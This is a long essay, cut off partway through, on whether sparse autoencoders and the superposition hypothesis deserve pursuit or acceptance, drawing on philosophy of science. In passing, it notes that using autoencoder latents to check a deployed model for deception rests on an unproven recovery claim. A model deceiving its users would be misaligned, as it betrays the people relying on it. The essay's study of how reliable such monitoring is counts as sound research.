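# Pursuing and accepting interpretability theories when the evidence is weak

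## Superposition, sparse dictionaries and what they claim

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained neural network works by breaking it into parts that a person can understand one at a time. Since 2022, much of the field has worked from two linked ideas. The first, superposition, is that networks store more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in French") than they have dimensions. The second is that a small auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, can recover those features. Researchers have done a great deal of work on both ideas, but the evidence for them in full-size language models is still weak. Philosophers of science have long distinguished between whether a theory is worth working on and whether it is worth believing, and that distinction applies to both ideas.

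### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, and the next layer computes a new list from it. The length of the list is the layer's dimension, and the vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many axes. Most of the arithmetic is linear (multiply by fixed weights, then add), with simple nonlinear steps in between. The relevant nonlinear step here is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A neuron is one entry of the list at a point where a nonlinear step acts on each entry separately.

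Interpreting a network one neuron at a time sometimes works in image models, where some neurons respond to curves and little else, but it mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

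If single neurons are the wrong unit, directions may be a better one. A direction is any fixed arrow in activation space, and it can run at an angle to all the neuron axes. Early evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen", as if one direction carried gender and another royalty. The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. It holds that an activation vector h is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions,

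h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present in the input. The hypothesis has some theoretical appeal, because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature stored in this form in a single step, by taking the dot product of h with a suitable set of weights. It also comes in two strengths. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, separate the weak version, on which some concepts are linear, from the strong version, on which all of them are. Researchers have reported counterexamples to the strong version in some models. Superposition needs only the weak one.

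The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. If any function of the input is a feature, then arbitrary mixtures of "cat" and "car" qualify. If only properties that people understand are features, the definition excludes properties that a network uses but people don't yet understand. They settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this definition is slightly circular and advised against getting attached to it. A loose definition does no harm in a toy model, where the experimenter decides what the features are, but it matters a good deal when someone reports having found the features of a real network.

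### Three features in two dimensions

A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that gives each feature its own perpendicular direction can represent only n features. In superposition, the network represents more than n features by letting their directions overlap. Three features in a plane are the smallest case that shows both the benefit and the drawback.

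Three arrows of length 1, w₁, w₂ and w₃, are at 120 degrees to one another, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. The reading of feature i from an activation h is the dot product of wᵢ with h.

Suppose only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, so that h = w₁. The three read-outs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two false readings are interference. Both are negative, so a ReLU sets them to zero and leaves 1, 0, 0, which matches the true values of all three features even though h has only two dimensions.

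Suppose features 1 and 2 are both present, so that h = w₁ + w₂. The read-outs are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The correct features show up, but at half their true strength, because the two arrows point partly in opposite directions. With all three features present, the arrows cancel and h is zero, just as it is when no feature is present.

The halving comes from a crude read-out. A decoder designed on the assumption that at most two features are present would recover the correct strengths, since any point in the plane other than the origin lies either along one arrow or between exactly two of them. The cancellation, however, loses information, and as Shi and colleagues note of this same triangle, no decoder can tell the full pattern from the empty one.

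Whether superposition helps therefore depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is either on or off, independently of the others, with probability p of being on. At p = 0.5, more than half of the inputs that contain any feature contain at least two. At p = 0.01, about 1 in 100 do. The alternative to the triangle is to store two features perfectly and guess the average value of the third, which gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The triangle with its ReLU gives 1.5p² + 1.5p³, which is smaller whenever p is below one third and about 65 times smaller at p = 0.01. Superposition helps only when features are sparse, meaning usually absent, because sparse features rarely interfere with each other.

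The trade-off is much better in high dimensions, because the number of directions that are nearly perpendicular, within some fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with the dimension. This leaves room for many more features than dimensions, though not necessarily exponentially many usable ones, because small overlaps add up when many features are present together.

### The toy models of 2022

People had speculated about superposition for some years before anyone showed a network doing it. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, set out to supply the demonstration with networks small enough to inspect completely. They invented the features themselves. Each input x was a list of n numbers, and each number was zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network squeezed the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and tried to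 rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions, multiplying h by Wᵀ gives the dot product of each direction with h, and b is a learned offset. Training minimised the squared difference between x and x′, with some features weighted more heavily than others.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on the sparsity S. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions along one line, and dropped the fifth. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. A comparison network without the ReLU always kept only as many features as it had dimensions. The triangle is another arrangement of this kind. Elhage and colleagues point out that an equilateral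 triangle is the best arrangement in a plane for three equally important and equally sparse features, each of which takes up two thirds of a dimension.

"Toy Models of Superposition" explains the pattern as a balance in the loss between the benefit of representing one more feature and the interference this causes. The ReLU shifts the balance toward representing more features, because negative interference adds no loss when only one feature is present. The switch from one arrangement to another was abrupt, which the paper compares to a phase change in physics. In another experiment, a network with 40 neurons was trained to output the absolute values of 100 sparse features, and it approximated them usefully with neurons that each served several features. So a toy network can use superposition for at least one simple computation as well as for storage.

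"Toy Models of Superposition" showed that superposition can happen but left open whether it does in real networks. It says that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and its open questions include whether there is a statistical test for superposition and how anyone could tell if the toy models are realistic. The synthetic data was built to be sparse and to have more features than dimensions, which are the conditions one would want to check in a language model. The best support the paper could offer was that the toy models fit what researchers had already seen. Real networks do contain polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as monosemantic ones, and in one well-studied image model the polysemantic share rises in the later layers, where features are plausibly rarer.

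That support is real, but polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition. Suppose two features each align with one of two neurons. Rotating both features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, but the features remain perpendicular and no information is lost. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found polysemantic neurons in networks with enough dimensions for every feature to have its own. Random starting weights had put several features on one neuron, and training left them there.

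Bricken and colleagues use a calculation to show a third route to polysemanticity, which does not require superposition. Suppose a network uses a single on-off neuron to help predict the next token, and four equally likely features A, B, C and D each call for a different token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the network can predict A's token but must guess among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for A or B, the network always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. The neuron that responds to two features gives the lower loss. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each cause.

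### Sparse autoencoders

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that superposition helps only if features are sparse, so if a network does store features as overlapping directions, it may be possible to recover them by searching for a set of directions from which every activation vector can be rebuilt using just a few at a time. This is an old problem known as sparse dictionary learning. The dictionary is the set of directions, and it contains many more directions than the space has dimensions.

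A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a cheap approximate method for solving it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use a form that is typical of the early work. It has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a number for each of the F dictionary entries:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of dictionary directions dᵢ:

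x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

Training adjusts the encoder weights eᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the offsets aᵢ and c to minimise the average over many activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the rest is a penalty on activity, weighted by the constant λ. Because any non-zero fᵢ adds to the penalty, the SAE learns to leave most of them at zero. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise shrink every fᵢ and stretch every dᵢ to compensate, avoiding the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways but keep the two-layer structure.

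Many researchers call the numbers fᵢ latents rather than features. This caution is worth keeping because the loss only rewards a sparse reconstruction, and the resulting directions may not be the ones the network uses.

Two numbers summarise how well an SAE does its stated job. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the spread of the activations around their mean:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

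where E is the average over inputs. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean. L0 is the average number of latents that are non-zero on a token. The two pull against each other, since using more latents makes reconstruction easier, so neither means much without the other.

Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms for sparse dictionary learning before settling on the SAE. They chose it partly because it trains easily on billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that are present in the activations in some mathematical sense but that the network itself cannot extract. An SAE's encoder is about as simple as one of the network's own layers, so the network can plausibly extract whatever the encoder can. This argument from similar architecture is reasonable, but it shows at most that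 the network could use a recovered feature.

### From 512 neurons to 34 million latents

The method grew quickly. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied it to a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that nobody understood. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and focused mostly on one with 4,096. Many of that dictionary's latents had a clear interpretation, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences.

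At the time, it was unclear whether any of this would work on a large model. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported results for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models; the report appeared on arXiv in 2026. They trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of the network, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 entries. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, though the SAE had been trained only on text. Others responded to errors in code or to deception. Turning a latent up or down changed what the model wrote in ways that fitted the latent's label.

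Other groups also trained SAEs. Shi and colleagues list one with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4, as well as Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs covering the layers of Google's open Gemma 2 models.

The experimenter chooses the dictionary size, so these figures are not counts of features. In the largest of the three Claude dictionaries, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves roughly 12 million live latents, which may overlap heavily. The Gemma Scope release warns that 30 million latents would not show that there are 30 million features. Templeton and colleagues called their own set of features incomplete and said that they lacked rigorous methods for judging whether it captures what the model computes.

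### Four claims

By this point a good deal has been bundled together under the word "features". In 2023 Bricken and colleagues asked outright whether models are really composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, and declared themselves agnostic. It helps to split the bundle into four claims:

- The packing claim is that real networks store features in superposition.
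- The recovery claim is that trained sparse dictionaries find the network's own features.
- The use claim is that the network computes with the features so found.
- The completeness claim is that nearly everything in the activations consists of such features.

Shi and colleagues draw finer distinctions, with six levels of claim that range from "this property is encoded somewhere in the activations" to "this account predicts behaviour it was not fitted to". They caution that the levels do not form a universal chain of implications. Likewise, each of the four claims here can be true while the next is false, even though the next reads like a natural step.

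Features can be packed in superposition even when an SAE fails to recover them. In the triangle example, suppose that features 1 and 2 occur together far more often than apart. An SAE can reconstruct w₁ + w₂ with two latents, one for each feature, at a penalty of 2λ, or with a single latent for the combined direction, which also has length 1, at a penalty of λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the loss favors the single latent. The dictionary then contains a direction that belongs to none of the three features, but explained variance and L0 don't reveal the error, and L0 even improves. Recovery can also fail in higher dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tested found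 fewer than a tenth of the directions.

Researchers can recover a feature that a network does not use, because networks represent a great deal by accident. Hänni and colleagues (2024) proved, in a result that Shi and colleagues discuss, that a linear map can recover a good approximation of the logical AND of every pair of inputs from suitable one-layer networks with random weights. Nobody has trained these networks, and no later layer depends on the ANDs.

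Something similar happens in trained models. The same survey describes an SAE, studied by Braun and colleagues (2024), in which 593 latents clustered around a single direction where the activations varied a lot. When the researchers overwrote that direction with values from other inputs, at every position after the first token, the model's output barely changed. The SAE had correctly described variation in the activations, but later layers hardly used it. One could reasonably define a feature as something later layers use, so that a direction they ignore doesn't count. But then examining activations alone cannot show that a dictionary has recovered the network's features, because every latent must first pass a causal test.

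A model can use the latents an SAE finds even when those latents don't capture everything the model needs. Marks and colleagues (2025) traced how a small language model, Pythia-70M, makes verbs agree with their subjects. According to Shi and colleagues, around 100 SAE latents explained most of the model's behaviour on the task, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Intervening on the latents changed the result, so the model was computing with them. But the model also needed the error, the part of each activation that the SAE failed to rebuild. When the researchers removed the error from the network's main pathway, the model broke down badly.

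Some of what a dictionary leaves unexplained may be impossible to represent with single directions. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that some language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles in two-dimensional slices of activation space, and that changing a model's position on the circle changes its answers to questions about dates. A single direction with a strength attached cannot express a position on a circle. This interpretation is in dispute, because ordinary one-dimensional features that tend to occur together can also form a ring when a layer compresses them. But if the circles are truly two-dimensional features, the completeness claim will be false of these models at any dictionary size, because a larger dictionary would only divide each circle into more pieces.

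## Working on a theory and accepting it are different stances

No one has established any of the four claims for a full-size language model, yet researchers have spent years working on them. Scientists have often worked on theories they had not accepted. In the nineteenth century, many of the chemists who worked on John Dalton's atomic theory were reluctant to accept it, and some regarded it as only a useful tool. Jöns Jacob Berzelius did extensive work on atomic weights while openly setting out the theory's difficulties. In *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, Nyrup (2017) interprets this work as an attempt to find out whether to accept the theory.

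### Laudan's two contexts

The philosopher Larry Laudan gave the distinction its standard form in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). In what he called the context of acceptance, scientists choose which of a group of competing theories to treat "as if it were true". In the context of pursuit, they decide which theories to work on, and Laudan observed that these are often "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals". Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, gives two examples of acceptance, both of which involve relying on a theory to get something else right: deciding whether it is safe to give a drug to a volunteer in a trial, and deciding how to design a measuring device.

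Laudan needed the context of pursuit to solve a puzzle that Paul Feyerabend had raised. Standards for accepting a theory ought to be demanding, and a new theory will usually meet them less well than an established rival because it has had little testing. If scientists worked only on theories they accepted, no new theory would get the work that might make it acceptable. Laudan answered that pursuit has its own criteria.

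*Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) adopts Peter Achinstein's list of what counts as pursuing a hypothesis. The list includes stating the hypothesis more exactly, connecting it with other hypotheses, applying it to new subject matter, and deriving and testing its consequences. It excludes taking any stand on whether the hypothesis is true, which means not only believing it but also believing that it is probable, or even that it is more probable than it was before one considered its competitors.

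Research on superposition contains every item on the list. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) replaces the loose formulation "more features than dimensions" with a number. It computes the entropy of a sparse autoencoder's activations to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to carry the observed features without interference. If that number exceeds the layer's actual dimension, the layer is in superposition. Elhage and colleagues related the hypothesis to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Templeton and colleagues applied it to a commercial model.

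Elhage and colleagues also derived a consequence that nobody had looked for. Training should settle at the level of superposition where a small change in either direction barely affects the loss, since otherwise it would have moved the network to a different level. Removing a little superposition from a trained network should therefore barely increase the loss.

The 2022 work linked superposition to adversarial vulnerability, the tendency of networks to be fooled by tiny, deliberate changes to their inputs. If the link holds in its simple form, training a network to resist such changes should always reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that it does so only when the task is hard relative to the network's capacity. When the task is easy, the number of features can grow instead. The measurement is valid only if the autoencoder's latents fairly represent the network's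 features, so the result depends on the recovery claim. But someone who thought superposition was probably rare could have run this test for the same reasons.

### Acceptance and belief

Nyrup defines accepting a hypothesis as regarding it, to some degree, as an established piece of scientific knowledge, and pursuing it as working on it. On this account, acceptance is an attitude rather than an activity like pursuit. Philosophers disagree about what the attitude consists of, particularly whether it requires belief.

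Bas van Fraassen rejects the view that science must aim at the truth about unobservable things. On his account, the only belief involved in accepting a theory is that it is empirically adequate, meaning that its claims about observable things are true. Acceptance also involves a commitment to dealing with future phenomena in the theory's terms. Someone could accept atomic theory in this sense and have no opinion on whether atoms exist. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, objects that this commitment combines using a theory with developing it. These are easily separated, since a person can use a theory for decades without trying to improve it.

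L. Jonathan Cohen instead distinguished belief from acceptance. For him, belief is a largely involuntary disposition to feel that something is true. Acceptance is a policy of using a claim as a premise, which a person can decide to adopt. A juror may believe that a defendant is guilty because of evidence the judge has excluded, and still refuse to use that evidence as a premise in reaching a verdict. Conversely, engineers design bridges with Newtonian mechanics, although they know it is strictly false, because its errors at that scale are far too small to matter.

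Accepting a theory is best understood as treating it as established enough to rely on, as if it were true, for a stated purpose. Newtonian mechanics is good enough for building bridges but not for the clocks on navigation satellites, so asking whether to accept it without naming a purpose isn't very useful. Similarly, superposition might be acceptable for deciding what size of dictionary to train next but not for certifying that a model is safe to release.

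### Entertaining, pursuing and endorsing

Pursuing a theory also differs from entertaining it, a weaker stance that Laudan listed separately. An episode from particle physics shows the difference. In the 1950s, physicists were puzzled by a set of particle decays. The masses indicated that a single kind of particle was decaying, but this was ruled out by parity conservation, roughly the principle that physical laws are the same for left and right. In 1956 T. D. Lee and C. N. Yang proposed that parity might fail in weak interactions, the kind involved in these decays, and suggested experiments to test the idea. Someone had mentioned the possibility before without connecting it to the puzzle, but it had aroused little interest, so until 1956 physicists had at most entertained it.

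Many of the physicists involved were confident that the experiments would refute the proposal. Nyrup's *How Explanatory Reasoning Justifies Pursuit* retells the story from Allan Franklin's history, which records that Richard Feynman bet 50 dollars to 1 against parity violation and lost. That bet makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of parity violation below 1 in 51. Physicists therefore spent time and money testing a hypothesis that many of them thought was almost certainly false, and spending those resources needs a justification that merely entertaining an idea does not.

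Scientists champion theories as well as test them, and in *Rational Endorsement* Fleisher argues that this calls for a separate attitude, which he calls endorsement. His example is Ellie, an entomologist who studies the Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the moth's bright wings warn predators that it is poisonous. A newer hypothesis is that moths use the colours and polarised light to signal to each other. Ellie thinks the warning theory is more likely, but she chooses to work on the signalling theory because few others do. She defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true, though outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

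According to Fleisher, a researcher who endorses a theory is ready to assert it, feels obliged to defend it, reasons from it as a premise, plans her research around it and sticks with it when contrary evidence appears. She does this within one field of research, with the aim of promoting healthy inquiry, and she must not know that the theory is false. Endorsement therefore requires more than pursuit, because one can test a theory without defending it, but less than belief. Fleisher holds that it is irrational to believe a theory one thinks is probably false, but that endorsing it can be rational. He argues that objections and contrary results sometimes turn out to be misleading, so a field whose members dropped a demanding project at the first bad result would lose some good theories.

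### Three hard cases

The Ising model is a grid of arrows, each of which points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. Physicists use it to study how magnetism appears and disappears as temperature changes. Duerr and Fischer cite it as a model that grossly and deliberately distorts its target. Nobody could accept it as a true description of a magnet, yet scientists widely consider it worth exploring. This would be a contradiction if pursuing a theory meant giving it some chance of being true. Nyrup suggests that people work on a theory they know to be false in order to develop it into one that could be true, or to find out whether it contains some truth that other theories miss. The relevant probability is then that of a claim about the model, such as "this model gets the onset of magnetism roughly right".

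The toy networks of 2022 are in the same position. They represent five invented features in two dimensions, and no language model is built that way. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) calls the toy network a "model organism" for superposition, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Researchers can study a toy network closely without believing that everything true of it is also true of language models.

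A second kind of case is a theory that everyone accepts and nobody needs to work on, such as the law of the lever. Nyrup points out that it makes as little sense to investigate a hypothesis with no chance of being false as one with no chance of being true, because either way there is nothing left to learn about its truth. In interpretability, for example, it is well established that a toy network can store more features than it has dimensions, and one more demonstration with five features would teach very little. But acceptance does not always end pursuit. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, note that the question of what deserves work also arises for accepted theories, and even for overthrown ones.

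The hardest case is probably the researcher who must argue for a theory that she doubts. Suppose Ellie gives the signalling theory a 20% chance of being true and the warning theory 70%. She can pursue the signalling theory and, according to Fleisher, endorse it. Whether she may write "the wing pattern is a signal" in a paper depends on the role of the assertion. Fleisher (2019), in *Endorsement and assertion*, distinguishes two roles that an assertion can play in research. In the advocacy role, a researcher asserts a theory in order to argue for it. In the evidential role, she adds to the information that the rest of the field relies on. At 20%, Ellie may assert the signalling theory in the advocacy role but not in the evidential role. If a conservation agency asks her whether bright lamps will disrupt the moths' signalling, she should start by saying that she gives the signalling theory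 a 20% chance of being true.

The same sentence can advocate a theory or report a finding. Colleagues who know the debate will recognise advocacy, but a reader from another field may take the sentence as a finding and build on it. Fleisher's account makes Ellie's conduct reasonable, but it relies on readers being able to tell advocacy from findings, and they often can't in fields that outsiders consult for practical advice.

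### What explanatory power justifies

Superposition is appealing in large part because it would explain a lot. Many philosophers hold that explanatory power is a reason to accept a theory, which they call inference to the best explanation. But Nyrup, following Peter Lipton, points out that "best" can mean either the likeliest explanation given the evidence or the hypothesis that would give the most understanding if it were true. Accepting the likeliest explanation is uncontroversial. The objection to accepting the most explanatory hypothesis is that the understanding it would give seems to be no reason to think it true. Lipton called this Voltaire's objection, after Voltaire's mockery of the idea that ours is the best of all possible worlds. The history of science gives the objection some force, since scientists have at different times regarded several incompatible theories as excellent explanations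 of the same phenomenon, and most of those theories must be false.

Nyrup's own view comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought that explanatory reasoning only puts a hypothesis on "the docket of cases to be tried". Nyrup supports it with a simple decision model. Research on a hypothesis H can end in accepting it, rejecting it or staying undecided. Count staying undecided as worth nothing and ignore costs. The expected value of pursuing H is then

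P(H) × [v(accept, true) × P(accept | true) + v(reject, true) × P(reject | true)]

+ P(not H) × [v(accept, false) × P(accept | false) + v(reject, false) × P(reject | false)]

where v is how much each outcome would add to knowledge, and is negative for mistakes. If understanding is one of the things that science is after, then a more explanatory hypothesis has a higher v(accept, true). Nothing else in the formula has to change, and in particular P(H) doesn't.

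Suppose two rival hypotheses each have a 20% probability of being true, and tests give the right verdict 80% of the time and no verdict otherwise. Refuting either hypothesis is worth 1. Confirming the more explanatory one is worth 10, and confirming the other is worth 5. Pursuing the more explanatory hypothesis then has an expected value of 0.8 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) = 2.24, compared with 0.8 × (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.44 for its rival. Nyrup compares this to treasure hunters who can search only one of two caves. If the treasure is equally likely to be in either, but one cave could hold twice as much, they should search that one, even though the larger possible treasure is no evidence that the treasure is there.

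In defense of the stronger view, Paul Thagard argued that scientific inquiry generally leads to the truth and that inference to the best explanation is a central part of it, so this kind of inference must lead to the truth as well. Nyrup replies that a process can be reliable even if some of its parts are not reliable on their own. Explanatory reasoning might contribute by picking out which hypotheses to test, while the tests separate the true ones from the false. Nyrup allows that explanatory power could turn out to be a guide to truth, but denies that anyone can take this for granted. Dellsén, in *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation*, takes a position somewhere between them. On his view, the inference serves mainly to find the most probable of the available explanations, for use as a working hypothesis in further research.

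Superposition would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things, but that doesn't show that superposition is real. Inferring it as the most likely explanation requires the other explanations to be improbable, and they aren't. Polysemantic neurons can also come from features that are merely rotated relative to the neurons, from accidents of training, or from a loss that favours sharing a neuron. Suppose that polysemantic neurons are certain if a network uses superposition and 80% likely if it doesn't. Finding them is then weak evidence, because they are almost as likely without superposition as with it, and it raises the probability of superposition from 50% to only about 56%.

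On Nyrup's reading, the same premise is instead a reason to test superposition, even for someone who gives it a 20% chance of being real. If it is real, one mechanism explains why neurons are so hard to interpret and why the problem seems worse where features are rarer, and suggests what kind of method might get around it. Learning that this was true would be very valuable.

Researchers in the field often leave it unclear whether they accept a theory or only think it worth working with. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes superposition as a "widely accepted explanation" of polysemantic neurons, and in the same paragraph reports a demonstration that regularisation or noise can also produce them. It then adopts the hypothesis to generate artificial data with known features. This is harmless, since the data will be in superposition whatever real networks do, but it doesn't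 settle whether the explanation deserves wide acceptance for real networks.

### "Pragmatically useful" but not much tested

Templeton and colleagues were more careful in their 2024 report on Claude 3 Sonnet. Under the heading "Limited Scientific Understanding", they wrote that they were "pretty persuaded" that features and superposition are "a pragmatically useful theory", but that "it still isn't that tested".

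The word "persuaded" expresses a belief that the theory is useful, which could be true even if the theory is false. They had good grounds for this belief, because the theory had suggested a method that produced millions of latents, many of them interpretable. This half of the sentence expresses pursuit, together with acceptance for a narrow purpose, because they relied on the theory to decide what to build and how to read the results. Engineers treat Newtonian mechanics in roughly the same way, except that they have a precise idea of where it goes wrong and by how much.

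In the half about testing, Templeton and colleagues declined to accept the theory as an established description of how networks work. Elsewhere in the passage, they found it quite plausible that some features are higher-dimensional shapes rather than single directions, as the circles for days of the week may be. If so, networks could still pack features into overlapping spaces, but a dictionary of single directions would be the wrong inventory of them. They also introduced their last point, that superposition and its implications are poorly understood, with the words "even if it is true", which people use about something they have not accepted.

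The researchers' claim of usefulness is open to challenge, because elsewhere in the same discussion they say that it isn't clear what the right objective for a sparse autoencoder is, and that the loss they minimise is only a proxy for interpretability. They were experienced, but they were judging their own results without an agreed measure of usefulness. Their judgement is a good basis for deciding what to work on next, but it would be a poor basis for arguing that a model is safe, which they hope interpretability will help to do. They say that this would require knowing that the analysis still holds on inputs unlike those it was developed on.

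Their introduction is slightly less careful. After presenting the linear representation and superposition hypotheses, it describes dictionary learning as the natural approach "if one believes these hypotheses". But someone who gives superposition a 20% chance of being true also has a reason to train a dictionary, if doing so takes few enough resources and would reveal something whether or not superposition is true. The field has not fully accepted the hypotheses since then. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* still treats the linear representation hypothesis as at best a useful approximation.

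### Does probability pull the stances together?

A sceptic could grant all these definitions but doubt that the two stances are separate in practice, and suspect that a reason to pursue a theory is just a weak reason to accept it. Nyrup's own formula includes P(H). Researchers prefer to work on ideas that might be true, and a result that makes a theory more probable usually makes it more attractive to work on.

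Philip Kitcher went further and argued that the standards for pursuing and accepting a theory are the same for a scientist working alone. If her aim is to have true beliefs, she should pursue the best-supported theory, because working on a theory that is probably false will tend to produce more falsehoods. On his view, it makes sense for some people to work on less likely ideas only in a community that divides its labour. Nyrup replies that testing a false theory with reliable methods produces a true conclusion, namely that the theory is false. Nyrup also argues that a poorly supported theory may have much more unexplored potential than the best-supported one.

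The weaker version of the objection is right that probability influences promise, but wrong to conclude that they are the same thing. The two hypotheses in the worked example had the same probability, yet one was much more worth working on. A higher probability can even make a hypothesis less worth pursuing. Suppose that most of a field already relies on some hypothesis, so that refuting it would be worth 10 and confirming it only 5. With tests as before, a test has an expected value of 7.2 to a researcher who gives the hypothesis a 20% probability, but only 5.6 to one who gives it 60%. If reasons to pursue a hypothesis were just weak reasons to accept it, raising its probability could never make it less worth pursuing.

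In the 1980s, physicists tested the hypothesis of a fifth force, about 1% as strong as gravity and acting over distances of around 100 metres. By the end of 1990 they regarded it as conclusively refuted, but some of them continued the experiments. According to Nyrup, they did so because the apparatus was already running and could test for other departures from Newton's law of gravitation. Nyrup concedes that they could be described as pursuing a different hypothesis by then. But there was little reason to believe the alternatives beyond their not having been ruled out, so plausibility still wasn't the reason for continuing.

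*Pursuit and inquisitive reasons* (2022) draws the same distinction between reasons to pursue a theory and reasons to accept it. We have a reason to pursue a theory if it is testable, comes with a useful analogy or suggests new experiments, even if none of these is evidence that it is true. The paper still counts these as epistemic reasons because they concern how to conduct inquiry well. Duerr and Fischer agree that evidence helps determine how promising an idea is, but deny that promise is only a weaker form of evidential support.

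Nyrup grants that Kitcher's worry is more plausible when scientists use a doubtful theory to solve some other problem, since errors in the theory can then pass into the answers. Research on sparse dictionaries includes both testing a theory and using it in this way. Researchers who train an autoencoder to see whether its latents match the network's features are testing the recovery claim, and will learn something if it is false. But when they read the latents of a deployed model to find out whether it is deceiving its users, they are assuming the recovery claim, and could not tell from the reading itself if it were false.

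## Why current tools cannot confirm the central claims

Researchers usually support the recovery claim by showing that a dictionary scores well on a set of standard tests. Those scores support the claim only to the extent that a dictionary that had not found the network's features would score worse. Several groups have checked, and on many of the tests such a dictionary would score almost as well.

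### Weak evidence

The strength of a result as evidence for a claim depends on its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

To update on the result, multiply the odds of the claim by this ratio. (The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.)

Suppose someone gives a 40% probability to the claim that a certain dictionary has found the network's features. If a true dictionary would pass a test 95% of the time and a false one 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a pass is about 1.06, and a pass raises the probability only to about 41%. If the pass rates for a second test are 80% and 20%, the ratio is 4, and a pass raises the probability from 40% to about 73%. A true dictionary is more likely to fail the second test, but a pass is much stronger evidence because false dictionaries seldom pass.

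Weak evidence is a result with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The term applies to results rather than tests because a test's two outcomes can differ in strength. A true dictionary fails the easy test 5% of the time and a false one 10%, so a failure halves the odds that the dictionary is true, lowering the probability from 40% to 25%. An easy test can therefore be worth running to catch false dictionaries, even though passing it is only weak evidence that a dictionary is true.

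Weak results can add up, but it would take about 26 independent passes of the easy test to match one pass of the hard one. If false dictionaries can pass every test for the same reason, the passes are not independent, and the later ones add almost no evidence. For example, a very large dictionary will contain some latent that happens to track almost any concept.

### Dictionaries with random parts

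To find out how a false dictionary scores, one can build one. Korznikov and colleagues did this in two ways.

Their synthetic experiment, with 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, gave the SAEs advantages they would not have on a real network. The dictionaries had exactly as many entries as there were features, the experimenters set L0 to the true average of 20 active features, and the features occurred independently of each other. A feature counted as found if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

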